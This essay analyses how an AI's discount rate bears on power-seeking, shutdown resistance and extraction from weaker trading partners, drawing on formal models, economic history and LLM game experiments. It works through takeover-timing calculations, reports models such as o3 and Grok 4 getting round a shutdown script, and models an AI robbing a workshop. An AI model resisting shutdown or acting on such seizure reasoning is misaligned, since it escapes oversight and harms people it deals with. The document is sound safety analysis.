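The discount factor can also change which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to four rooms. The agent can spend one step in any of them, then must enter a cell it can never leave. The second leads to a corridor that takes one step to cross, followed by four rooms, and the agent can stay in any one of them for good. The best of four random draws averages 0.8, so the first door gives a power of 0.8 − 0.3γ and the second 0.5 + 0.3γ. The second door therefore gives more power only when γ is above 0.5. That threshold rises to about 0.84 if the corridor takes 10 steps to cross, and to about 0.97 if it takes 100. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) makes the same distinction between short-term power, which matters when γ is near 0, and long-term power, which matters when it is near 1.

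Some of the theorems by Turner and colleagues hold for every discount factor. They show that if one action leads to all the options that another does, and more, the first action tends to be optimal. "Tends to" means that if one reshuffles any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the first action as the second. These theorems don't apply to the two doors, because neither door leads to a copy of everything behind the other.

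The theorem most relevant to shutdown assumes that γ is 1, so the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular final state, such as being shut down. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they make no such conjecture about impatient agents.

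A later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar also requires a patient agent, as Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Krakovna and Kramar take a goal under which shutting down is best and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, shutting down is no longer best. Suppose that after the swap the agent gets 0.5 per step while shut down and 1 per step in the other state, but nothing during the five steps it takes to get there. It will avoid shutdown only if γ⁵ is more than 0.5, so γ must be above about 0.87.

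These theorems show what most possible goals favour, but training doesn't pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good goal, which makes some goals likelier than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the result also depends heavily on how shutdown is modelled. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. By the same theorem, most goals now favour entering Dreamland, although the agent is no more useful or dangerous there than when it is off. If Thorstad is right, patient systems are less likely to seek power than the theorems suggest, and impatience would prevent less harm.

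### Comparing the rate with the speed of the plan

Carlsmith gives a more practical condition. An AI has reason to attempt a takeover only if it cares about consequences far enough in the future for the takeover to succeed and for the AI to then use the power it gained. An AI that cares only about delivering coffee in the next five minutes has no reason to attempt a takeover that would take six. Carlsmith finds the argument that advanced systems will meet this condition somewhat hazy. Developers will want systems that can, for example, make money over the next year, so those systems will probably care about outcomes at least that far ahead, but it doesn't follow that they will care about the whole future.

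A simple model shows how high the discount rate would have to be. Suppose a plan costs the agent c a year for T years. With probability p it then succeeds and yields b a year for good, and otherwise it yields nothing. Under exponential discounting, the plan is worthwhile if

p·b > c(e^(ρT) − 1).

If h is the half-life, e^(ρT) equals 2^(T/h), so the threshold depends only on how many half-lives the plan takes. The table shows how large p·b must be.

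| Half-life | Plan takes 1 hour | 1 day | 30 days | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03c | 1c | 1 billion c | 10²²⁰c |
| 3 months | 0.0003c | 0.008c | 0.26c | 255c |
| 3 years | 0.00003c | 0.0006c | 0.02c | 0.59c |

A discounting half-life of three years hardly deters an agent from a two-year plan. If success would bring in 100 times as much per year as the preparations cost per year, the agent would go ahead with a 0.6 percent chance of success. With a half-life of three months, it would refuse the same plan even if success were certain. With a half-life of one day, the two-year plan is hopeless, but an hour-long plan is still attractive. The half-life would have to be ten minutes before an hour-long plan needed an expected payoff of 63 times the preparation cost, with both measured per unit of time.

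Increasing a plan's payoff only slightly increases how long a plan an exponential discounter will accept. The longest it would accept takes h × log₂(1 + pb/c), where h is the discounting half-life. That is 5.7 half-lives if p·b is 50 times c, and about 20 if it is a million times c. A designer who knew that every dangerous plan would take at least a year could therefore rule out nearly all of them with a half-life of two weeks, without knowing exactly how much the agent would gain.

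This protection depends on the shape of the discount curve. A hyperbolic discounter's weights add up to infinity, so a gain that lasted for ever would justify any finite cost. Even if the gain lasts only 100 years, an agent with the human benchmark of k = 0.013 per day would find a two-year plan worthwhile once p·b exceeded about 0.61c. An exponential discounter with the same half-life of 77 days would require more than 700c. The hyperbolic agent might still put the plan off for ever if p·b is below about 9.5c, but that is a poor safeguard if the agent can commit its later self to the plan.

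The effect of discounting also depends on its cause. Suppose an agent has no pure time preference and discounts only because it faces a hazard rate of 1 a year of being shut down. If the hazard were permanent, a two-year plan would need a p·b of at least about 6.4c. But if success would also cut the hazard to 0.1 a year, the threshold falls to 0.64c, because the agent would expect to benefit from the results for ten years instead of one. An agent that is impatient because it is frequently replaced therefore also has a stronger motive to prevent its replacement, and only pure time preference would limit that motive.

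### What an agent would pay to stay switched on

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether designers can build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He calls an agent minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would accept achieving less at an earlier step to achieve more at a later one. He proves that such an agent will sometimes give up part of its goal early on to prevent or cause its own shutdown later, and that more patient agents will give up more.

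His example is an agent that discovers facts. To be reasonably useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Now suppose that someone will shut the agent down at the second step unless it spends the first step preventing this. If it doesn't interfere, it finds 50 facts at the first step and none at the second. If it interferes, it finds none at the first step and 101 at the second. The same preference therefore leads it to interfere. With exponential discounting, this happens whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.495.

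The proof also assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, including a long run against a short one. An agent that prefers to keep running will accept a loss to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers to stop will accept a loss to cause it. An indifferent agent would accept a loss to prevent shutdown in some cases and to cause it in others.

Suppose an exponential discounter would keep working at a steady rate indefinitely if it were not shut down, and places no value on anything after its shutdown. To avoid shutdown, it would give up as much as it now produces in a time of 1/ρ, where ρ is its discount rate. This is about 4.3 years' worth of work if the half-life is three years, and about 35 hours' worth if the half-life is one day.

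Thornley thinks that training agents to be impatient, by giving them less reward for later achievements, is a promising way to limit resistance to shutdown. But he says that every degree of impatience leaves the agent either less useful or still willing to give something up to interfere with shutdown, and people would have to make sure that interfering always required a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. For example, an agent willing to give up thirty-five hours of work to avoid shutdown would still have reason to interfere if it could disable the switch in a few minutes.

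The best-known tests on current models also involve very short delays. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and kept working 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted, o3 resisted 2 percent of the time and Grok 4 resisted 72 percent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested when the instructions explained how to comply. The models only had to finish the next few problems, so no plausible discount rate would have prevented this behaviour, and the results are little evidence of how much the models value the distant future.

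Thorstad also objects that Thornley's theorems leave out what an agent learns from a request to shut down. His dog drops things it finds in the street when he tells it to, even though it would like to eat them. An AI that cares about people might take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would do great harm. If so, patience could make the AI more willing to stop, because a patient AI would give more weight to harm in later years. Whether patience makes a system harder to shut down therefore depends on what the system values. Thornley doubts that anyone could currently be confident of giving a system a strong and general enough aversion to interfering with its off switch. Impatience might help, because a weak aversion is more likely to hold if the agent has less to gain by overriding it.

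### Agents with an end date

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the usual reason to expect resistance to shutdown as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2022 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, replied that an agent can still fetch the coffee today if it is dead tomorrow. If an agent's goal covers only what happens before midnight, switching it off at midnight doesn't interfere with that goal. People could then decide each morning whether to start another agent, and a series of short-lived agents could work on a long project.

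One advantage of an end date over a high discount rate is that the agent has less and less to lose from shutdown as the date approaches. At 11 p.m., the agent with a midnight deadline would give up at most an hour's worth of work to avoid being shut down. An exponential discounter with a half-life of one day would always give up about 35 hours' worth. A planner that always looks 24 hours ahead, like the hour-by-hour version of Holtman's, would give up as much as 24 hours' worth however long it had been running.

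The agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown before its deadline, and it might take over a laboratory at noon if that made it more likely to deliver the coffee by midnight. Like Holtman's planner, it also ignores any damage that appears after its deadline. A hard deadline can produce silly choices in ordinary work too. An assistant that cares only about the next five minutes would choose terrible coffee now over excellent coffee in five minutes and one second. A discount rate avoids this because one more second makes almost no difference to the coffee's value.

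### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley's main proposal separates patience from resistance to shutdown by dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer finding 101 facts to 50 if both runs ended at the same time, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. It could therefore be perfectly patient about its work without having any reason to give up anything to delay shutdown.

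Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in 2026. The agents collected coins on small grids and could make the game last longer by going to a particular square. The training method, DReST ("discounted reward for same-length" runs), reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which teaches it to choose between lengths at random. This discount does not depend on delay. Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly the agents chose between lengths, and how close they came to collecting the most coins possible for the length they chose. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

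Thorstad objects that the second measure leaves out a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent lengthens the game and collects 100, while an agent that chooses the length at random collects 50.5 on average. The second agent still gets a perfect score, because it always does as well as possible in the time it has. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

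This indifference matters more if the agent needs to look after itself to do its job. If people decide how long a coding assistant runs, its indifference causes them very little trouble. But a drone that treated a flat battery as just another way for its run to end would be as likely to let the battery run down as to recharge it. For long projects, the method still seems a better starting point than extreme impatience, though good results on small grids are only weak evidence that it would work in a system that understands what its off switch is for.

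### Acting early, or for someone else

Impatience could also lead a system to attempt a takeover sooner, when it is less likely to succeed. Suppose its chance of success is 10 percent today and will be 90 percent in three years. With a half-life of three years, waiting halves the value of success, so the later attempt is worth 0.45 of a certain success today. An attempt now is worth only 0.10, so the system waits. With a half-life of six months, the later attempt is worth only 0.014, so the system prefers to try now. Even then, if failure would leave it with nothing, it will try only if success is worth more than ten times as much to it as carrying on as normal.

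For a single system, people would much rather face the attempt with a 10 percent chance of success than the one with a 90 percent chance, and a failure would warn them while they could still respond. This advantage shrinks if many systems make the same calculation, because the chance that at least one of 22 independent attempts succeeds is about 90 percent. Failed attempts can also do serious damage. An impatient system also has less reason to protect its reputation or maintain an exchange with people, which the next section discusses.

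Impatience also doesn't stop a system from helping with another agent's long-term plan. A patient AI or a person could offer it an immediate reward for copying some files or leaving a door unlocked, and the impatient system wouldn't have to care what happened next year. Designers would therefore have to control the offers that other agents can make to such a system as well as its own plans.

### The cost in usefulness

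Thornley argues that less patient agents are generally less useful, and that an agent without even minimal patience would appear to be "flailing wildly", since each of its steps may be a tiny action. How much usefulness is lost depends on the task. With a half-life of three months, an agent would still value the result of a month-long project at 79 percent of its full value, while a two-year bid for power would need a p·b of 255c. At present, a range of discount rates would therefore deter an agent from slow plans while leaving it useful for most of the work people give it. Rewarding the agent at each stage, as in myopic training, could widen that range.

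Faster systems would narrow the range of discount rates that are both safe and useful. If a system could carry out the two-year plan in ten weeks, its designers would have to cut the half-life from three months to about nine days to deter it equally well. Tasks that depended only on the system's own speed would shorten in the same proportion, so their rewards would be discounted no more than before. But customers, courts and suppliers wouldn't speed up. A reward that depended on a reply in a month's time would be worth only a tenth of its full value to the system, so the impatience needed to make a very fast AI safe would do most harm to work that involves waiting for people.

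## The case that an impatient AI would extract from weaker parties

A high discount rate discourages slow bids for power, but it also makes an AI care less about what it would lose later by robbing someone today. An AI that seizes a weaker trading partner's property gains at once, and its main loss is the gains that trade would have brought gradually over later years. An impatient AI would ignore much of that loss.

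The worry is extraction, which means taking from a weaker party in a way that leaves it worse off or less able to produce later. An AI that handles a small firm's orders and payments could do this in an afternoon, without an elaborate takeover plan.

### When seizing pays more than trading

Suppose an AI buys parts from a small workshop. The trade is worth g to the AI in each period, after paying for the parts. The AI could instead empty the workshop's bank account and sell its machines, for a one-time gain of S. The workshop would then close, and the AI would get only d in each later period, perhaps from another supplier.

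If the AI's discount factor is δ per period, trading for ever is worth

g + δg + δ²g + … = g/(1 − δ)

and seizing now is worth

S + δd/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that trading is at least as good if g ≥ (1 − δ)S + δd. When S is larger than d, this means

δ ≥ (S − g)/(S − d).

With S = 10, g = 1 and d = 0, the threshold is 0.9. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep trading, and one with a factor of 0.85 would rob the workshop. If the AI can find another supplier that is nearly as good, so that d = 0.8, the threshold rises to about 0.98, and the AI with a factor of 0.95 would rob the workshop too. If d is as large as g, even a very patient AI gains nothing by holding back. The next section covers that case.

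Leaving the workshop alone is an investment. The AI gives up 9 now (the 10 it could seize, less the 1 it gets from trade) and earns an extra g − d in every later period. The return is 11 percent per period when d = 0 and about 2 percent when d = 0.8. If a period is a year, the AI will hold back only if its annual discount rate is below that return. Most of the language models in EconEvals made choices that fitted rates between 3.8 and 7.5 percent. An AI that actually had such a rate would trade when d = 0 and seize when d = 0.8.

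The same condition can be written in continuous time. If trade brings in a steady g per year and the AI discounts at a rate ρ, it will seize when S is larger than (g − d)/ρ. The table shows how large S must be for the AI to seize, measured by how long the AI would take to earn that much through trade.

| Half-life | Loot that makes seizing worthwhile, d = 0 | The same, d = 0.8g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 35 hours of trade | 7 hours of trade |
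| 3 months | 4.3 months of trade | 26 days of trade |
| 3 years | 4.3 years of trade | 10 months of trade |
| 30 years | 43 years of trade | 8.7 years of trade |

This makes impatience harder to use as a safeguard. A half-life of three months would deter most bids for power that take two years and still leave a system useful for month-long projects. But the same system would rob any partner whose property was worth more than about four months of trade. Most businesses are probably such partners.

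The risk of retirement has the same effect here as impatience. If a system can enjoy its gains only while it is running, and its hazard rate of retirement is 1 a year, it would seize anything worth more than a year of trade.

The argument assumes that the AI can quickly use what it takes, as it could with money or computing time. It doesn't apply to a half-built factory unless the AI could sell the factory to someone more patient, because an impatient AI would discount the factory's future output as heavily as it discounts future trade.

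It also assumes that the seizure will succeed. If the AI has an even chance of failing and getting nothing, now or later, the threshold with d = 0 falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. If the chance of success is 10 percent, the expected loot is 1, no more than the AI gets from one period of trade, so it will keep trading whatever its discount factor. Locks that make success this unlikely can therefore protect the workshop from even the most impatient AI.

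Finally, the AI in this example cares only about its own gains. Suppose it counted 95 percent of the workshop's loss as its own. Seizing 10 would then be worth only 0.5 to it, less than one period of trade. Because the workshop suffers the loss immediately, a high discount rate doesn't make the AI give it less weight. Impatience leads to seizure only in a system that gives little weight to the people it would take from and follows no rule against taking from them.

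### What changes when the victim can't retaliate

Economists usually study cooperation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. If each player will respond to one defection by defecting for ever, cooperation is worthwhile for a discount factor of at least

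(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The formula is the same as for the workshop, with 5 in place of S, 3 in place of g and 1 in place of d. But the 1 is what remains after the other player decides to punish the defector, and the workshop makes no such decision. The AI loses the trade only because a ruined workshop can't make parts, and it loses hardly anything if it finds another supplier.

The weaker side's patience also stops mattering. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players need a high enough discount factor to sustain cooperation, since either could defect. The workshop could care about the next century and still be unable to hold the AI to the arrangement. Cooperation is also harder to restore afterwards. Two players who have been punishing each other can cooperate again in the next round, but the workshop has already sold its machines and dismissed its staff.

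Other people can sometimes retaliate on the victim's behalf. Suppose the AI trades with ten identical workshops, and all of them would stop dealing with it if it robbed one. Robbing one would get it 19 in that period (10 in loot and 9 in trade) and nothing afterwards, while trading with all ten would get it 10 every period. The threshold falls from 0.9 to 9/19, or about 0.47. Retaliation lowers the threshold only if the AI has to rob the workshops one at a time. If it can rob all ten at once, it gets 100, and the threshold goes back to 0.9.

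### Bandits who stay and bandits who leave

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), gives the best-known historical version of the argument. Its example is China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in the territory apparently much preferred Feng to the roving bandits, even though he was also robbing them.

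Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect to lose whatever they make produce very little, so there is soon little left to steal. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can take a regular share instead, and he will collect more in total if people still have a reason to work. He also has what Olson calls an "encompassing interest" in his territory. If he collects a third of any increase in its income, he gains from spending on order and other public goods as long as each extra dollar raises that income by more than three dollars. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and the roving bandit to a wolf.

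The bandit's restraint depends on how long he expects to stay. According to Olson, a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that will yield less tax during his rule than the asset is worth. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and earns 10 a year, and the ruler takes a third of that, or about 3.3. Even if he doesn't discount the future, he has to expect to rule for 30 years before leaving the mill alone is worth as much as taking it. A shorter expected rule may be enough if taking the mill would stop people from building others. A ruler who thinks only about the next year will also default on his debts and print money to spend, and one with no reason to consider the future will behave like a roving bandit again.

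Olson supports this with examples, which he calls "almost beyond counting", of monarchs and dictators who seized property, defaulted on loans or debased their coins. He also suggests that subjects had good reason to mean it when they wished the king a long life, and that hereditary succession was popular partly because a king who cares about his heirs thinks further ahead. These examples fit the theory, but kings often confiscated property because they were losing a war or had run out of money. Such kings also tended to have uncertain futures, so it is hard to tell how much of the confiscation came from the short horizon itself.

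A case from colonial America comes closer to a controlled comparison. The Dominion of New England, which lasted from 1686 to 1689, had two appointed rulers, first a local and then a foreigner. Both tried to profit personally from land. According to Goldberg's *Bankers, Bandits, and a Folk Theorem*, the local ruler set up a nominally private bank based on land, and his successor then declared all land titles invalid, which ended the bank. Goldberg considers this a natural experiment on the two kinds of bandit. It is a good illustration, but the two rulers may have differed in many ways besides how long they expected to stay.

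#### Where a long horizon did not help

A secure ruler may still take a great deal. Olson expects a stationary bandit to set whatever tax rate brings in the most revenue, and cites the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain as rulers who collected all they could. A long horizon gave them a reason to keep the economy productive, but no reason to leave people more than that required.

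In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are much better than roving ones, and cites Stalin and Mao. Each held power for about a quarter of a century and pursued policies that led to famines in which millions died. Cowen objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizing business. A ruler who wants to transform society or destroy his enemies may ruin his subjects even if he is patient.

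Olson doubted that absolute rulers could be trusted for long. He writes that no long, unbroken line of them in history has kept respecting their subjects' property and contracts. Even a patient ruler can't make a binding promise, because no court can overrule him and his successor may be less patient.

Olson accepts that elected leaders may have shorter horizons than the typical autocrat, yet property is safest in stable democracies, where people confidently set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. He credits independent courts and the rule of law. If he is right, limits on what the stronger side can do have protected the weaker side better than the stronger side's patience has. Such limits would presumably also protect people who deal with a powerful AI better than the AI's patience would.

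Rivalry can also cancel the benefits of ruling one territory for a long time. The economist Stergios Skaperdas (2011) argues that when several rulers each own a territory, they spend everything they save by providing security on contests with one another. Several AI systems competing for the same resources might likewise have less to gain from looking after a weaker partner that a rival could soon take.

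### Rulers who discount

The political scientist Margaret Levi explicitly includes the discount rate in her theory of "predatory rule", in her 1988 book *Of Rule and Revenue*. Rulers in this theory try to raise as much revenue as possible. How much they can raise depends on their bargaining power and on the costs of making and enforcing agreements, and their discount rates determine how much they care about revenue in later years. A ruler who expects to be overthrown soon will discount heavily and take more now, even if high taxes drive farmers off the land. A secure ruler has more reason to build a tax system that people will tolerate.

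Olson dislikes the phrase "predatory state" because it hides how much better off people are under a stationary bandit than under anarchy. His disagreement with those who use it is mostly about words. Both sides think that the stronger party will take as much as it can over whatever period it cares about, and that a short period is worse for its victims.

Republican Rome, one of Levi's cases, sold private companies the right to collect taxes in some provinces, typically for five years at a time. A company had little reason to care what the province could pay after its contract ended. The companies' behaviour fits the theory well, though they also had to recover the high prices they had bid for their contracts, and the governors who should have restrained them often failed to.

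The effect of a ruler's discount rate is hard to isolate in the historical record. Historians have to infer the rate from how secure the ruler seemed, and insecurity also affects his behavior in other ways. A threatened ruler may need money for soldiers this month, or may have to buy the support of powerful subjects by taxing them less. Coats and Pecquet, drawing on Levi, point out that the costs of making agreements and supervising officials often keep rulers from simply maximizing the present value of future taxes, so a ruler's behavior can't be predicted from his patience alone. The evidence does support the weaker claim that a ruler who expects to lose power soon has one more reason to plunder.

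### Using up a slow-growing stock

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that the sole owner of a fishery or a herd may make the most money by destroying it, even if the owner fully understands the consequences. Many people had blamed overfishing on the lack of a single owner, since each crew knows that a rival will catch whatever it leaves.

Suppose an owner has 1,000 whales, and the population can grow by at most 50 a year. Catching 50 every year forever is worth 50/ρ whales today, where ρ is the owner's yearly discount rate. Catching all of them now is worth 1,000. If ρ is above 5 percent, the owner does better by killing every whale at once. This is the workshop problem with S = 1,000, g = 50 and d = 0.

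Clark's result holds only if the last whale sells for more than it costs to catch. Scarce animals are harder to find, and the rising cost of catching them may save the last few. The mathematics is sound, but the history of whaling doesn't show how often owners behave this way, because fleets from several countries competed for the same animals. Even a fleet with a discount rate of zero would have had reason to catch a whale before its rivals did.

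If an AI had a discount rate of 50 percent a year and could take what people own, it would be in the position of Clark's owner, with people in place of the whales. People would be a very slow-growing stock, since the world economy grows at roughly 3 percent a year. By its own standards, the AI would lose little by using them up.

However, Clark's owner doesn't have to be impatient to kill the whales. An owner saving for a grandchild might kill them too, because money in the bank grows at 8 percent a year and whales grow at 5. An AI with no pure time preference would do the same if it could invest the proceeds in something that grew faster than its partners. Clark's result therefore shows that a high discount rate is dangerous to slow-growing partners whatever its cause, and choosing a low time preference for the AI would remove only one cause.

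### Language models told how much the future counts

No published experiment seems to give an AI the choice in the workshop example. The closest evidence comes from games between equals. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), nine copies of a language model played a donation game. Each round, software paired players at random, and one player in each pair could either give up 1 unit so that the other gained 5, or do nothing. That player became a receiver in its next round, and no pair met twice.

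A player could therefore never repay the one who had helped it. Instead, each receiver posted a public message about how the giver had behaved, which later givers could read before deciding whether to help. If everyone refuses to help players with a bad reputation, a player who gives loses 1 now but avoids losing a gift of 5 in the next round. Giving is worthwhile if the player's discount factor is at least 0.2.

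Zhu and colleagues wrote the discount factor into the prompt and instructed the player to maximize its own discounted reward. They tried 0.1, which is below the threshold, and 0.5 and 0.99, which are above it. The table shows how often the givers gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
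| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. At a factor of 0.1, DeepSeek's model calculated that the expected loss from a damaged reputation was smaller than the 1 unit it would save by not giving. At 0.5, it calculated that giving was worth more. GPT-4o mini gave almost every time, even when this was clearly against its interest. Results for several other models varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's figures, for example, have standard errors of more than 20 percentage points.

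The experiment also included games at a discount factor of 0.99 in which receivers could not post messages. Giving then brought no later benefit, and none of the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models ever gave anything. Telling these models to be patient made them generous only when generosity would benefit them later. An AI's patience may therefore not protect a weaker party that can't report how the AI has treated it, unless the AI also gains from keeping that party in business.

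Putting a discount factor in a prompt tests whether a model can reason about incentives, but it doesn't reveal the model's own time preference. The donation game therefore can't show that any of these models would exploit anyone unprompted. It does suggest that a capable system with a high discount rate of its own would understand what that rate implied and act on it.

### A game that might end at any moment

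In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that a game would end, which has the same effect on incentives as varying a discount factor. They ran tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. Each tournament began with 24 players: two copies each of ten simple programs and two language models. One program, for example, copied its opponent's last move, and another defected for the rest of the game once its opponent had defected. After each of the first four phases, the types that had scored well gained players at the expense of the others.

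The models' prompt included the probability that the match would end after each round. If that probability is 10 percent, each round has 0.9 times the weight of the one before it. At 25 percent the factor is 0.75, and at 75 percent it is 0.25, which is below the 0.5 that cooperation requires.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
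| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating when another round became unlikely, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. In the last of these tournaments, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places, and a program that always opens by defecting took the other 8.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 2 and 96 percent is far too large to be chance. GPT-4o mini's play in the donation game also took no account of the future, which suggests a stable tendency to cooperate. Gemini sometimes gave too much weight to a modest risk that the match would end. In one match with a 25 percent chance of ending, its written reasoning favored short-term points, although at that risk enough future play remains for cooperation with a forgiving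 opponent to score better.

These results are about a hazard rate, not impatience, because even a model that cared equally about all times should defect more often if the game will probably end before anyone can punish it.

In both studies, the players were equally strong and each could face consequences for its actions. A closer test would let one model trade with or rob a partner that could not respond. Researchers could use the figures from the workshop example and tell the model that its discount factor is 0.95. A model that reasons correctly would trade when d is 0 and seize when d is 0.8. The test would reveal more about the model's own priorities if the prompt left out the discount factor and the loot were something that would help the model with a real task, such as computing time. The models tested so far are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and a stronger model might refuse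 to rob anyone, whatever it was told about the future.

### An older result that points the other way

In an early DeepMind experiment that varied the discount factor during training, the more patient agents were more aggressive. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of small neural networks on two simple video games. In one, Gathering, two players collected apples worth 1 point each. A player could also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earned no points.

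In Wolfpack, two wolves chased a prey animal, and both earned more if they were close together when one caught it. Leibo and colleagues counted firing the beam in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack as defection. In both games, agents trained with a higher discount factor defected more readily.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that impatient players don't attack in Gathering because the benefit is delayed. A player has to spend time aiming when it could be picking apples, and benefits only later, when it has the apples to itself. When the apples grew back very quickly, even patient players left their rivals alone, because removing a rival wouldn't have let them eat any faster. Leibo and colleagues offer no similar explanation for Wolfpack.

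These networks were tiny by present standards and learned habits instead of reasoning about the future, so the result is weak evidence about how a modern system would behave. But it does show that the workshop example assumes the loot arrives at once and the cost comes later. In Gathering, the cost came first. If robbing someone takes months of preparation, or pays off only after the victim is out of the way, a high discount rate makes the robbery less attractive.

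## The case that patience extracts more, or that the rate makes no difference

As in Gathering, patience can make an agent more aggressive in economic models of bargaining and war, where the side better able to wait often takes more or has more reason to fight. A different objection to the workshop argument is that patience protects a weaker party only while the stronger party needs the weaker one. Once an AI loses nothing by doing without people, its discount rate may no longer matter.

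### Patience as bargaining power

The workshop example took the price of the parts as given, but if the two sides bargain over it, the AI's patience affects the terms. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players dividing a pie. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer a period later. They take turns until they agree. When both players discount the future, the less patient one loses more from delay.

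Let x be the share the first player keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share the second keeps when its turn comes. The second player will accept anything worth at least as much as waiting a period for y, so the first offers δ₂y and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Combining the two gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 makes the first offer to a workshop with a discount factor of 0.90, the AI keeps about 92 percent of the gains from trade. If the factors are swapped, it keeps about 9 percent. The other side accepts the first offer, so the patient side never has to carry out its threat to wait.

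If offers follow each other quickly enough, it stops mattering who goes first, and the first player's share approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the first and second players' discount rates. An AI that actually had a rate of 5 percent a year, like the rate that fitted GPT-5's answers, would get about 87 percent when bargaining with a person at the adult average of 33 percent. An AI with a half-life of three months would get about 11 percent against the same person.

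The weaker side therefore gets better terms from an impatient AI, but even a patient AI's hard bargain isn't extraction, because a workshop that keeps 8 percent of the gains from trade is still better off than one that doesn't trade. The better terms also don't make up for the impatient AI's stronger motive to rob the workshop. Suppose the AI would gain nothing more from trade after a robbery. At a discount factor of 0.99, keeping 92 percent of each period's gains is worth 92 times one period's total gains. At 0.90, keeping 9 percent is worth less than one period's total gains. The impatient AI would therefore seize property worth about a hundredth of what it would take to tempt the patient one.

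Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round of bargaining. If the player who makes the first offer has the lower cost, that player gets the whole pie, even if the difference is tiny. An AI that can haggle all day at a cost of a few pence might have this advantage over a busy shop owner, whatever the AI's discount rate.

Real bargainers don't follow the theory exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the results. The model that fitted the data included a bias towards refusing unfair offers. A patient AI that demanded 92 percent from people might therefore often get no deal.

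### When a longer future encourages conflict

Patience supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because each player can punish the other later. But it can undermine cooperation when a single fight could permanently disable the loser. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) showed that in their model of conflict, the two sides waste more when they value the future more. They also waste more when their resources grow faster, because the winner then gains more.

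McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, give a simple version. Two sides compete for a prize that yields income every period, and each spends e per period on arms. They can share the income peacefully, but only if both stay armed. If they fight, they destroy an amount D of this period's income, and the winner then has all the later income and no further need for arms. They will fight if their discount factor is above

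D/(D + 2e).

Peace avoids the damage of war but requires both sides to keep paying for arms indefinitely. The more they care about later periods, the more attractive it is to fight once and end that expense.

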